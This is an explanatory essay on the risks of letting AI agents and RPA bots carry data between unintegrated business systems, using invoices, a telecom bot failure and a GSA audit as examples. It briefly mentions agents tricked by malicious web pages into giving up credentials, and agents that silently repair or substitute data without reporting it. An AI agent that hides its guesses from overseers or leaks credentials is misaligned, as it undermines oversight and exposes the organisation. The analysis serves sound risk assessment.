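# Risks of using AI agents to move data between systems that were never integrated

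## How people, software robots and AI agents carry data between separate systems

Most organisations run many separate software systems, such as those for purchasing, accounts, staff, customers or patients. Some of these systems exchange data through an integration, a connection that engineers build and maintain, which defines in advance what data is transferred, its format and its meaning. Many others have no integration, so someone has to read a record in one system and type it into another. Specialists call this a "swivel-chair process", after the clerk who turns from one terminal to the next.

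There seems to be a lot of it. In a survey by Workday, which sells business software, one in four UK workers spent seven or more hours a week on chores such as copying information between applications and reconciling conflicting data, according to ITPro's *‘Too many employees are serving as the human middleware’*. (Workday has an interest in the answer, so the figure is best taken as a rough one.)

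During the 2010s, many companies automated part of this copying with robotic process automation (RPA), which uses scripted software robots ("bots") to imitate a person's clicks and typing. AI agents are now taking over more of it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools, programs or screens and choosing each step based on the result of the last. With a paragraph of instructions, an agent can connect two systems that nobody ever integrated. This makes agents attractive, but it also creates the risks, because building an integration forces people to agree on what the data means and who may access or change it, and an agent lets them skip that step.

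### One invoice

For example, a company might buy ventilation filters from a supplier that also services the ventilation units. The supplier emails an invoice as a PDF. The company's purchasing system holds the order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Its accounting system holds the supplier's bank details and pays the bills. These two systems don't exchange data, so a clerk copies it from one to the other.

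The clerk's job is mostly interpreting and converting data, using rules that few companies fully write down. The invoice lists ten boxes of filters, but the purchasing system counts single filters, so the clerk multiplies by twelve, the number in each box. The total is written as 1.240,50, but the accounting system requires 1240.50. The date, 03/04/2026, could fall in March or April, but the clerk knows that this supplier writes the day first. A line marked "Ref." gives the supplier's own delivery number, although the purchasing system uses the same label for the company's order number.

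Next the clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, line by line, a check accountants call a three-way match. The result can change during the work. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a task with six supplier invoices, one of which no longer matches after a correction for rejected units. In the same task, the first attempt to post an invoice returns only the status "submitted", so the agent must check the ledger to find out what happened. A clerk who has been misled by that status once will know to make this check.

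The clerk also notices things nobody asked them to look for, such as a bank account that differs from the one on last month's invoice or a price per filter that has doubled. The clerk could still enter the data in either case, but one who finds it odd can call the buyer or walk over to the warehouse. The clerk also cannot release the payment. A manager does that under separation of duties, the rule that no single person or account may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction.

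*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing an agent's mistakes to their causes, gives an example in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The supplier's record shows an approved status, a low risk rating and a flag for review by the procurement department. The agent ignores the flag because its written instructions do not mention it. The matching order shows procurement approval as pending, but the agent notes that the amounts agree and treats the match as complete. Its instructions were out of date, as company policy now required a review of any invoice above $25,000. A clerk with the same instructions might have made the same mistake, but could also have noticed "pending" beside "approved" and asked about it.

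### Three replacements for the clerk

The first replacement is a built integration. Engineers work out how a record in the purchasing system corresponds to one in the accounting system, and write a program that moves it through the two systems' APIs. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and its schema is the machine-readable description of the fields and values it accepts. The engineers write the multiplication by twelve and the order of day and month into the program once, where other people can read and test them. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) points out that many integrations are never built because building and maintaining them would cost more than the business expects to gain.

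RPA avoids that cost by leaving both systems as they are. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes it as working "outside-in", through the same screens that people use. Somebody records the clerk's clicks, or draws them as a flowchart, and the bot replays them, often without involving the IT department. But people tend to record the "happy path", the invoice with nothing unusual on it. A bot will multiply by twelve if its script includes that step, but it will not flag the bank account as unusual.

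An AI agent starts without recorded steps or an agreed mapping. It reads the PDF invoice and the systems' schemas or screens, and works out as it runs which value belongs in which field. It can save the result as a program. If it doesn't, it has to work out the mapping again for the next invoice, the new mapping may differ from the last one, and there is no written mapping for anyone to review.

Software that replaces the clerk also needs a way to log in. A careful engineer gives an integration its own account with narrow permissions, or an access token, which lets a program act in a system on someone's behalf without that person's password. Bots and agents often use a person's login instead. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a script and an agent, each built to fetch breast-examination reports from a laboratory portal that had no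 integration with a patient-record platform. Both used the physician's credentials, with her authorisation, and the agent received them in the text of its instructions for each patient.

### When somebody renames a field

Suppose an update to the accounting system changes the label "PO number" to "Order reference". The clerk reads the new label and carries on.

The built integration keeps sending the field's old name. If the schema is strict, the API rejects the request, the invoice does not go through, and an engineer gets an error message. Ideally the engineer has had notice of the change. *Renames the parameter for custom settlement timing on the Balance Settings API* (2025), a notice from the payments company Stripe, announces the change from `delay_days` to `delay_days_override`, labels it as breaking and ties it to a dated version of the API. The field is optional, and Stripe applies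 its default timing when a customer requests no override. If an API ignored unknown names, missing the rename of such a field would cause money to arrive on the wrong day, and nobody would get an error message.

What the RPA bot does depends on how its author programmed it to find the field. *Plover* (2026), which presents a system for supervising screen-based agents, attributes the brittleness of RPA to fixed selectors (the addresses of elements on a page) and pixel anchors (positions on the screen). The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, an article for IT managers, recommends that bots search for the field's label instead of its position, but notes that the label may change in the next release. A bot that cannot find its label stops, which is a nuisance but is easy to see. It is worse when a bot goes by position and types the order number into whatever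 field is now in the old spot.

The agent handles the rename best. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested how accurately a small open model produced tool requests from 300 dialogues, before and after changes to the tool's interface that left its function the same. Renaming and reordering the fields lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 76.0%, while adding one extra tool with a similar description lowered it from 75.7% to 71.0%. For the invoice, this suggests that the "Order reference" rename is a smaller risk than an update that puts "Supplier reference" right next to it. The experiment kept the meaning of every field fixed, so it didn't test what happens when a label stays the same but its meaning changes.

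### Format errors, semantic errors and silent errors

A format error is damage caused by the receiving system storing or reading the data differently. For example, the supplier's number in the purchasing system might be 00417. The accounting system stores that field as a number, so it drops the leading zeros and files the invoice under 417, which may belong to another supplier or to none.

In a semantic error, the data arrives intact and in a valid form but means something different in the receiving system. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example from company databases in which the same identifier column appears in two tables but holds an account number in one and a service identifier in the other. If both of the invoice's systems have a column named `account_id`, the value 20718 could be the company's account with the filter supplier in purchasing and a service contract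 for the roof ventilation unit in accounting. An agent that matches columns by name will then charge every filter in the building to the roof unit, even though every field is filled, every value is valid, and the monthly total is correct.

A silent error is a wrong result with no error message or other sign of failure. If the invoice has two pages and the agent copies only the lines on the first, the posting succeeds and the company underpays. Format errors can be silent, but semantic errors nearly always are, because the data breaks no rule that a machine could check.

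Chattopadhyay and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how many errors a validator, a program that compares each request with the schema, can catch. With all the interface changes in place, the model got 85 of the 300 requests wrong, and the validator flagged 63 of them as malformed or incomplete. The other 22 were valid in form, so a schema check alone would have let them through. Some of those were probably harmless, since the strict scoring also penalised differences in wording.

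### How often people get it wrong

All of this has to be judged against how accurate the clerk was. The consultancy ISG has promoted RPA with a promise of "100 percent accuracy", compared with a textbook figure that people fail in 5% of attempts to enter ten digits. Measured error rates for people are well below that.

The broadest evidence comes from clinical research, where staff type patient data from forms into databases. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. The pooled error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed the data once, and 0.14% with double entry, where two people type the same form independently and a third settles the differences. When people had to find the data in a medical record and interpret it, the rate was 6.57%.

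The clerk's job involves both typing and interpreting. A company that processes 200 invoices a day, with 20 fields each, would make about 12 wrong entries a day at the single-entry rate and about 6 with double entry. If reading the invoices were as hard as reading medical records, it would make more than 260. These comparisons are loose because most of the underlying studies had no control group, and their ways of counting errors can shift a rate by a factor of two or more. Garza and colleagues also suspect that researchers were more likely to publish low rates than high ones.

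Error rates are much lower on simple forms. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared these methods on the same patient questionnaires, with about 21,600 check-box fields. Single entry produced eight errors (0.37 per thousand fields) and double entry produced one (0.046 per thousand).

Double entry works because the second person does not see the first person's answer. Looking over finished work is a much weaker check. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) randomly assigned 195 students to single entry, double entry or entry followed by a check by eye. The students who checked by eye left about thirty times as many errors as those who entered everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who entered it once without checking. The same weakness may apply when a company has a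 person review what an agent has typed.

The experiment by Schulz and colleagues is a rare direct comparison of a script and an agent on a real task. In two rounds a week apart, each program made 456 decisions about which of the listed documents to download. The script got 5 wrong (98.9% accuracy) and the agent 16 (96.5%). The agent took about thirteen times as long per patient and cost about six times as much per report. It was also less consistent, missing five reports in the first round and none in the second for the same patients. The paper nevertheless lists a complete-download rate of 100% for both programs, which is hard to reconcile with the five missing reports unless a report fetched in either round counts.

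In some of its five errors, the script saved the wrong content without stopping, because its rule was to take the largest frame on the page and that was the wrong one. The agent ran on a small, cheap model from 2025, and its main advantage, handling layout changes, went untested because the portal's layout never changed. Schulz and colleagues did not measure how often the physician made mistakes by hand, and a wrong download is a different kind of error from a mistyped field, so the 3.5% and the 0.29% are not directly comparable.

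### Should agents be the connectors?

Marro and Torr, two researchers at Oxford, think that agents will connect nearly everything and that this is good. Agents can translate between data formats and operate screens designed for people. Marro and Torr call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data through adapters that an AI makes on demand. A software company that closes its API to keep its customers from leaving gains little, because an agent can use the web page instead. As evidence that universal interoperability is close, they cite a benchmark of web tasks on which the best score rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. Organisations with old systems and few engineers, such as charities and local authorities, stand to gain most.

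Marro and Torr acknowledge several drawbacks. A malicious web page can trick an agent into giving up credentials. Agents can invent mappings or leave out critical fields, which corrupts data silently. Somebody has to maintain every prompt and parsing rule, which adds to technical debt. People who used to do the work become passive monitors. Marro and Torr consider all these problems solvable. They propose signed documents that set out what each agent may do, a program that checks every action against them, and a way to halt or reverse the agent's work. They reject the stricter option of confining agents to narrow tasks and having a person check each outside action before it takes effect, because they think it would sacrifice too much speed and flexibility.

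The research and advisory firm Forrester takes nearly the opposite view. Its government clients had been asking whether they could stop spending money on integration and wait for agents. Forrester's *Public Sector* answers that AI makes poor integration a more urgent problem. Its argument that an AI cannot reach the data without integration looks weak, because an agent can use the screen, as the clerk did. Forrester's stronger argument is that a developer who meets a confusing API can experiment for a few hours, ask its owner at the next desk and remember its quirks afterwards, while an agent can do none of these. This is partly out of date, since an agent can now experiment for hours and keep notes, though it would be unsafe to let it experiment on the live ledger. But the colleague at the next desk often knows things that appear in no schema, and an agent will not ask about them unless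 somebody has given it a way to ask and it recognises that it should. Forrester's *Agentic AI Runs On Integration, Not Data Lakes* recommends that companies manage agents' connections like any other integration, with version control, monitoring and access rules. Forrester sells advice on this subject. Neither side measures how often an agent acting as a connector corrupts a record.

The two positions overlap. Marro and Torr accept that an agent with only a schema must guess at business rules that developers would know, and they want providers to publish plain-language explanations alongside their APIs, which is close to what Forrester asks for. Ahmed, writing about agents that query company databases, likewise argues that the mapping between one system's identifiers and another's belongs in a maintained registry, not in a prompt. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to connect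 systems first and add safeguards along the way, or to settle the meanings first. Nobody would build an integration for a transfer that happens twice a year, so the agent should be compared with a tired clerk. For two hundred invoices a day, Forrester's position is stronger, because a wrong mapping does a lot of damage before anyone notices and settling the meanings once is soon worth the effort.

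### The person left watching

The worry about passive monitors goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes watching the automation. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who run a process by hand notice when something behaves abnormally, provided they look at it as part of the job. Once the job is automated, they stop noticing, and in time they also lose the skill needed to step in. One of her recommendations was that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which they do not do when they make a semantic error.

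She also noted in the paper that making operators keep a written log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, some clerks will type a changed bank account number without questioning it. Office work does, however, allow more time for checking than a chemical plant. A company can run a reconciliation at the end of the day, comparing counts or totals in the sending and receiving systems to find lost or altered records. This would catch the missing second page, but not the filters charged to the roof unit.

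Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users click through one permission request after another until they stop paying attention to what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) makes the related point that a person can keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. Much of the direct evidence on agents that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programmers supervising coding agents. Applying it to invoices is therefore an inference, but a modest one, because checking by eye worked so badly in Barchard and Pace's experiment.

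Using an AI agent instead of a clerk to copy data between systems carries three risks. First, the agent has access to many systems, so one mistake or stolen key can affect all of them. Second, data can change form or meaning in transit without triggering an error message. Third, the checks that people made while copying disappear, often before anyone has listed them.

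## A telecom company's repair bot and what is known of RPA failures

In early 2018 an Australian telecom company put a bot between its customers and the operators who dealt with their network faults. The company expected to save more than 25% of its operating costs but allegedly wasted about $11 million. This account comes from *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), a copy of a blog post in the public AI Incident Database. The blogger claims to have seen the failure "up close and personal". The post does not name the company and the database has no other report of the incident, so everything below rests on one insider's word.

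The writer calls the bot an AI program but describes fixed checks that led to one of three predefined actions. That makes it much closer to older, scripted automation than to an AI agent.

### All incidents or none

Every network incident went to the bot, which ran checks based on the problem the customer had reported. It first tried to repair the fault remotely. If that failed, it treated the case as needing a visit and issued a work order for a technician. It passed a case to a human operator only when neither a remote repair nor a visit seemed to fit.

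Within a few weeks the company noticed that the bot was sending out far too many technicians. Visits are expensive and had always been the last resort. The team later found that some incidents made sense only to a human operator, who would have handled them differently. The post gives no example, but suppose twelve households on one street report dead lines within an hour. An operator would suspect the cabinet on the corner and send one technician to it. A bot that handles each report separately would fail to repair any of the lines remotely and send a technician to each household.

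The order of the actions probably made this worse. A failed remote repair is weak evidence that a visit will help, but it was enough for the bot to order one. Many cases that its rules covered badly would therefore have ended in a visit, the most expensive action, when they should have gone to a person.

The company could not simply switch the bot off, because it had no other route for incidents. Either all of them went through the bot or the operators had to handle all of them by hand, and the company had already let those operators go. So it kept the bot running while a second project, which lasted more than a year, tried to fix it. The $11 million is the writer's figure for wasted operating costs, with no explanation of how anyone arrived at it. The writer is also inconsistent about how quickly the company noticed the fault, first putting it at a few weeks and later complaining that detection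 took even longer than the repair. (Perhaps the company saw the extra visits early and understood the cause late.)

The company could have taken the cheap precaution of sending one incident in ten straight to human operators. The rate of visits for those incidents would have shown what was normal, and the company would have kept some practised staff and a working way to handle incidents without the bot. The precaution applies equally to AI agents, because it depends only on how the company routes the work.

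### Where "30 to 50% of projects fail" comes from

People who write about RPA often repeat that 30 to 50% of first projects fail, which would make the telecom company look typical. The figure seems to come from EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure in which the consultancy said it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail. EY did not say how many projects it had counted, and it probably saw a higher failure rate than is typical because, by its own account, companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the same range to "an EY study".

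The brochure doesn't define "fail" either, but its list of ten common mistakes makes it fairly clear that failed projects are those that run late, cost too much or save less than promised. In its worked example, an automation that should take two to four weeks takes ten to fifteen, and senior managers lose faith in it. None of the ten mistakes is a bot entering wrong data, so by this standard a bot that went live on time and cut costs would count as a success even if it put undetected errors in the ledger.

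One of the ten is that staff whose work a bot has taken over "drift off" to other tasks, such as giving customers better service, so the planned savings never appear. EY therefore wanted companies to plan the release of staff as part of the project. At the telecom company, staff who had moved to other tasks could have returned to their old work. EY also advised companies to start by automating about 70% of a process and leave the most valuable 30% to people, which would have served the telecom company better.

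### Wrong data at volume

There is less evidence about bots that damage data. Brites's master's thesis, *Risks of Robotic Process Automation* (2022), lists 88 risks drawn from 107 publications, 20 of which mention bots that stop or malfunction. But 78 of the 107 were web pages or technical reports, and the count measures how often people write about a risk, not how often it happens.

The mechanism of these failures is well understood. *Five Robotic Process Automation Risks To Avoid*, a 2017 article from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, points out that a programmer can break a bot by changing a screen object's internal name, which users never see. The bot may then keep running and corrupt data, because it will not stop to ask a question as a person would.

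The script in the experiment by Schulz and colleagues did this on a small scale when it saved the wrong part of a page. The team first blamed the size of the browser window, and found the faulty rule for choosing a frame only by going through the logs. A department whose bot kept no logs would have had only the wrong files to work from. In some cases the script had also tried to read a frame that was still loading. The failures stopped after the team corrected the rule.

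A bot also repeats a mistake much faster than a person can. Brites describes a scenario in which a developer points a bot at the wrong source field, testing misses the mistake, and the bot spreads it through the company's data. With the ventilation company's invoices, a script that swaps day and month would misdate nearly every invoice from the first twelve days of a month without triggering an error. The accounting system would reject dates from the 13th onwards, which would reveal the problem. EY reports a real case in which an investment bank's bot was emailing customers their end-of-day trade confirmations although the address fields were empty.

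### Bots that IT does not know about

Because RPA needs little programming, a department can build its own bots. Oliver Wyman compares them to the spreadsheets and small databases that office staff built around 2000, which companies later spent large sums tracking down and replacing. If nobody has documented a bot, the IT department may update a screen without knowing that the bot relies on it. Brites cites a survey by the consultancy Protiviti in which 61% of companies new to RPA let individual department heads approve projects, compared with 34% of the most advanced users.

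EY's brochure, by contrast, lists letting IT lead as the first mistake and attributes delays to heavy documentation and approval steps. It still recommends that IT help govern the bots and manage changes to them. But a company that judges a project by how soon it goes live will be tempted to skip the tests that find wrong data.

*The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, by Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), is the main peer-reviewed paper on these problems in accounting. It draws on interviews with professionals from various companies and identifies five challenges. Companies use RPA as a "quick-fix Band-Aid" and leave the underlying systems as they are. Bots can cause serious control and security problems. Companies underestimate the true cost, which includes maintenance. Governance is difficult because central control has to leave room for departments to try things. Employees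 lose their knowledge of the process. On the control problems, the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* explains that companies can easily introduce bots without adequate oversight, which may lead to unauthorised activity and data breaches.

Interviews can show that these problems happen, but not how often. The same limit applies to *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation* (Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel, 2024), which uses interviews with consultants to sort the difficulties into process-related, technical, resource-related, psychological and coordinative ones. In a quantitative study, Lai and Hsieh (2025) compared 86 Taiwanese companies that had adopted RPA with a matched group and found that managers manipulated reported earnings more after adoption, probably because controls were weak at first. This finding concerns oversight and doesn't measure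 how often bots enter wrong data.

### Losing the people who could take over

In *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, Oshri and Plugge (2021) interviewed 15 people at KAS Bank in Amsterdam, when five bots were running 20 financial processes there. In a trial, 20% of transactions came back as exceptions, cases the bot could not complete, such as a numeric field with letters in it. At that rate, a bot meant to handle 2,000 transactions a week would leave 400 for people. Employees also had to check the bots' reports before these went to clients. The bank had people for both jobs because it had made hardly anyone redundant.

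Some of them disliked the new work. They used to enter whole records and now repaired single fields, often unable to see clearly where the data had come from. Several looked for other jobs. The bank also found that most employees knew only their own step of the process, so the developers struggled to piece together the whole.

Employees who keep their jobs can still fall out of practice when software does the work. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm through 25 interviews with 16 people. In 2008 the firm had bought specialised software (not RPA) that calculated the depreciation of its clients' fixed assets and filled in the tax reports. The software worked very well, and the accountants stopped questioning its figures, rarely opened the function that explained them, and paid less attention in training. One colleague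 was responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date.

After seven years the managers replaced the software with a general system that lacked this function, and the colleague left soon afterwards. Some months later the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between depreciation for accounting and for tax, because the old software had done so automatically. "We kind of didn't even know" that it did, one accountant told the researchers. Consultants from the old software's supplier had to trace the error, and the accountants spent a long time relearning the work from manuals, old files and courses. Because the software had made no mistakes, the firm could not have learned from an error log that its staff were losing the ability to do the work by hand.

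This case involves one firm and one unusually complicated task. In the doctoral paper *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* (2025), Mirispelakotuwa calls research on the problem in RPA "nascent" and reports that employees keep some of their knowledge of the process. Companies sometimes take work back from bots, but Artur Modliński and colleagues, who interviewed managers about this for *Rolling Back to Manual Work* (2022), found it to be rare. The reasons included new laws, coding errors and a lack of experts or money for updates, according to Science in Poland's *Scientists investigate trend of people taking over jobs of robots*.

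### Does checking a bot mean doing its work again?

Alexiou (2020), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation*, an article in the ISACA Journal for IT auditors, argues that having people check bots' work defeats the purpose of using the bots. He is mainly concerned with bots that read numbers off the screen by character recognition, which may miss a decimal point and turn $1,000.00 into a far larger sum. Companies respond by having a person check the results, but people tend to agree with a bot, especially one that is seldom wrong. A thorough check means doing the task again, which cancels the savings. Alexiou would prefer that programs read the data directly, without displaying it on a screen.

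He offers no data, but his point about agreement fits Barchard and Pace's experiment, in which checking by eye helped little. His point about cost is weaker, because a company does not have to redo everything.

A company can have a person redo a random sample of the invoices. If a share *p* of invoices contains an error and the person redoes *n* of them correctly, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one invoice in ten contains an error, redoing 29 gives a 95% chance of finding one. That is about 15% of a day's work at 200 invoices a day. If only one in a thousand contains an error, the same chance requires redoing 2,995 invoices, or about fifteen full days of work, and Alexiou's point holds again. Sampling suits scripted bots fairly well, because a faulty script tends to make the same mistake on every invoice of the same type. It suits agents less well, because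 their mistakes can change from one run to the next, as they did in Schulz and colleagues' experiment, so a sample without errors one day is weaker evidence about the next day's invoices.

A company can also have a program compare every record in the two systems. This can help when an old system exports a nightly list but accepts new entries only through its screens. The bot types the entries, and the program checks the exported list against the other system's records, which would catch a lost decimal point in any record with little extra work. Alexiou could reply that a program able to read both systems could have moved the data itself, without a bot, and sometimes that is true. The comparison would not catch a wrong rule that it shares with the bot. If an engineer wrongly believes that a box holds ten filters and writes that into both programs, their results will match and the comparison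 will not reveal the error.

Checking thoroughly means redoing the work, but a second program can do much of it, provided it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If the clinic in Schulz and colleagues' experiment had run both the script (5 errors) and the agent (16 errors) and asked a person to settle only the disagreements, that person would have had at most 21 of the 456 decisions to review. Running both programs would have cost about 22 cents per report. Errors that both programs made would have gone unnoticed. There could have been at most five of these, though some overlap is plausible because the two programs shared the code that filtered examinations by date and name.

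### What an agent repairs and what it covers up

According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established RPA platforms now offer workflow blocks that call an AI agent, and these workflows typically start on a schedule or an event and run unattended.

An agent should avoid many of the failures of rigid scripts. It can find a button that has moved, and it doesn't need the hidden name of a screen object. At the telecom company, an agent that could see all open incidents might have noticed that twelve lines on one street were dead. It would not have helped with the lack of a way to bypass the bot or the lack of staff.

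The same flexibility can hide problems that would have stopped a script. An agent at KAS Bank might read "1O0", typed with a letter O, as 100. It would usually be right, and the number of weekly exceptions would fall from 400. But the bank's employees used the exceptions to trace bad data to its source, which they couldn't do if the agent corrected errors without reporting them. At the investment bank, an agent that found an empty address field might use an old address from the customer's file. The confirmation would then go out without raising an error, possibly to somebody who should not see it.

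Instructions can add to this. Schulz and colleagues told their agent to work around technical error messages from the interface, such as a loss of focus between browser tabs, rather than start again. This is sensible because an agent that restarts after every glitch may never finish. But if an update to the accounting system removed the "Order reference" field and left "Supplier reference" in its place, a script looking for the old label would stop and leave the exception to a person. An agent told to work around obstacles may instead enter the order number in the remaining field, and the company would see only an invoice that posted successfully. Requiring the agent to list every value it repaired and every field it substituted would return some of these cases to a person, but only those in which the agent recognized that it was guessing.

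## The US General Services Administration's bots and their access rights

A bot needs a login for every system it copies from or types into, and its access grows faster than the number of logins. A bot that works in *k* systems can do anything that any one of its logins allows. It can also copy data from each system to any of the other *k* − 1, which makes *k*(*k* − 1) routes, counting payroll to the staff directory and the staff directory to payroll as two. Five systems give 20 routes and ten give 90, though the company probably wanted only three or four of them.

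The formula assumes that the bot can read and write everywhere. If it can read *r* systems and write to *w*, and *b* systems are in both groups, there are *rw* − *b* routes. A bot that reads ten systems and writes to only one of them has 9 routes instead of 90, whereas removing one of the ten systems entirely would still leave 72. Limiting where a bot can write is therefore a cheap way to limit where it can put wrong data. (It does less against theft, because a thief only needs to read.)

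A clerk with ten logins can move data along the same 90 routes, but copies one record at a time. When the clerk leaves, the personnel department normally tells IT to close the accounts, but nobody tells IT when a department stops using a bot unless that is somebody's job.

### One account that can create a supplier and pay it

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Suppose the clerk at the company that buys the ventilation filters can add a supplier and its bank details, but only a manager can release payments. The company then gives an agent both rights so that small bills don't have to wait for the manager.

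A fraudster emails an invoice for an emergency repair, a kind of bill the company pays without a purchase order. The agent finds no such supplier in the accounting system, so it creates one with the bank details on the invoice, as the clerk would for any new supplier. It then posts the invoice and releases the payment. The agent's account has permission for every step, so the system raises no error.

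Before the change, the fraudster had to get a fake invoice past two people. If each missed one in ten, and their mistakes were independent, one in a hundred would get through. If an agent does both jobs from a single account and is as careful as either person, one in ten would get through. The real difference is probably smaller, because a manager who trusts the clerk will not check independently.

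The conflict is harder to spot in a company that keeps supplier records in one system and pays from another. One administrator sees that the account can create suppliers, and the other sees that it can release payments. Both permissions are ordinary, so somebody would have to list the account's rights across both systems to notice the problem.

### Sixteen security plans

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's landlord and central purchasing agency, had trouble keeping such lists. It began using bots in 2018, the year the White House budget office recommended them to federal agencies, and by December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 retired. These were scripted RPA bots. *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), GSA's security policy for them, allows AI in bots only by exception, with extra approval from two security officials.

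The evidence on the bots' access comes from *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), a report by the GSA Office of Inspector General, the agency's independent watchdog. Its auditors worked from October 2022 to March 2024. They selected 20 of the 119 active bots, found that these used 16 systems, and read each system's security plan. Because they chose the bots by judgement rather than at random, they could not project the results to all 21 systems that bots used. This matters little here because all 16 plans were bad, which would be a poor result even if the other five were perfect.

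A system security plan describes how an agency protects a system and must identify every connection and data flow in and out of it. GSA had not updated any of the 16 plans as its bot policy required. Seven did not mention bots, and ten did not list and authorise the non-human accounts that GSA uses to run them.

GSA has a partial defence that the auditors did not discuss. According to the policy's change record, a March 2020 revision dropped the requirement to update security plans for "simple" bots, those that pass a set of risk questions. The auditors did not say how many of the 20 bots they audited were simple. The defence is only partial because a separate agency-wide policy required the plans to document all data flows.

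GSA did have a procedure for listing its bots. Under the 2023 policy, a security officer for the bot programme enters each new bot in a tracking inventory and receives diagrams of its data flows. But someone responsible for the payroll system, for example, would check that system's security plan to see which accounts could enter it, and the bots might not be listed there. The programme's security manager and security officer told the auditors that updating the plans was outside the programme's responsibilities, resources and authority. The auditors replied that the programme was uniquely placed to know which bots used which systems. The security manager and the agency's chief information security officer later agreed that the programme should at least track whether the plans were updated.

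These lists matter more because of how the bots log in. GSA's "attended" bots, which an employee starts, run under that employee's login and can do whatever the employee can. "Unattended" bots run on their own under non-human accounts, and the 2023 policy lets several bots share an account if they need the same permissions. A system's log may then show which account changed a record but not which bot was using it. The auditors didn't publish how many systems each bot could enter, so nobody outside GSA can work out how many routes between systems its bots had.

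### Three checks that nobody carried out

GSA's policy had also required three kinds of monitoring. The first, baseline monitoring, was supposed to alert managers when a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to, but the programme never developed the ability to do this.

The second was a weekly review of each bot's activity log, to find errors in its logic or processing. The policy sensibly gave this job to the bot's custodian, the employee who runs it and is likely to know what its work should look like. But programme managers told the auditors that custodians had never received access to the logs, so they could not have done the reviews. The auditors assessed GSA against the March 2020 version of the policy, so the weekly review had been impossible for almost three years when GSA dropped it.

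The third was a full annual review of each bot's security controls and activities to decide whether GSA should keep using it. The programme did not complete these reviews.

Programme managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, four months into the audit, GSA published a revised policy that dropped the three duties. It also turned the required updates to security plans into "suggested actions". The auditors objected that GSA had made these changes in response to their questions, without first assessing which controls the bots needed.

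The revised policy keeps parts of the old duties. Developers of unattended bots still record each bot's expected run time, how often it should run and its average number of file reads and writes, "where possible and practical". Baseline monitoring would need these figures, but GSA had dropped the duty to monitor bots against them. The policy also still has a heading for an annual review, although the yearly work under it is mainly a review of privacy documents.

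The requirements may have been realistic. Reviewing 119 logs every week means 6,188 reviews a year, or about 1,550 hours if each takes 15 minutes. GSA had claimed in its 2020 financial report that its bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year, so the reviews would have taken less than 1% of the time saved.

In a separate audit in November 2023, the GSA Office of Inspector General found the 240,000-hour figure used in that comparison inaccurate and unreliable, because GSA had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots. GSA had also not tracked what the bots cost. But even if the bots saved only a tenth of the hours claimed, the weekly reviews would have taken about 6% of that saving. A better argument against the reviews was that a person who reads an uneventful log every week will soon stop noticing things, as Bainbridge warned. That is a reason to have a program compare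 the log with the expected figures and alert a person when they differ, rather than to stop checking the log.

### Retired bots, open accounts

When GSA retires a bot, its custodians and developers no longer need access to the bot, or to the systems it used unless their other work requires it. The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians in total, and GSA removed access within 14 days for one of them.

Two custodians of a bot that handled social security numbers kept their access for over four months after the bot was retired. Seven custodians of another bot with similar data kept theirs for almost ten months. Eight people still had access when the auditors asked, and GSA then removed it promptly. The retired bots had 13 developers, and the programme's director said that GSA had not removed their access to any of the bots or their systems, some of which held financial and procurement-sensitive information.

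The director said that nobody had thought about how to retire bots when setting up the programme. Staff had requested removals informally and kept incomplete and conflicting records, and GSA could not document that it had removed access for three custodians. In June 2023 the programme introduced a removal process with a 30-day limit, which covered custodians but not developers.

GSA disputed the 14-day standard. It said its access policy requires only that someone *notify* the account managers within 14 days, and that it reduces the risk by promptly disabling the bots themselves. GSA seems to be right about the wording, since the auditors describe the rule the same way. But four months and ten months are late under either interpretation, and disabling a bot does not remove a custodian's or developer's own login to the systems the bot uses.

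### Could a bot delete thousands of records?

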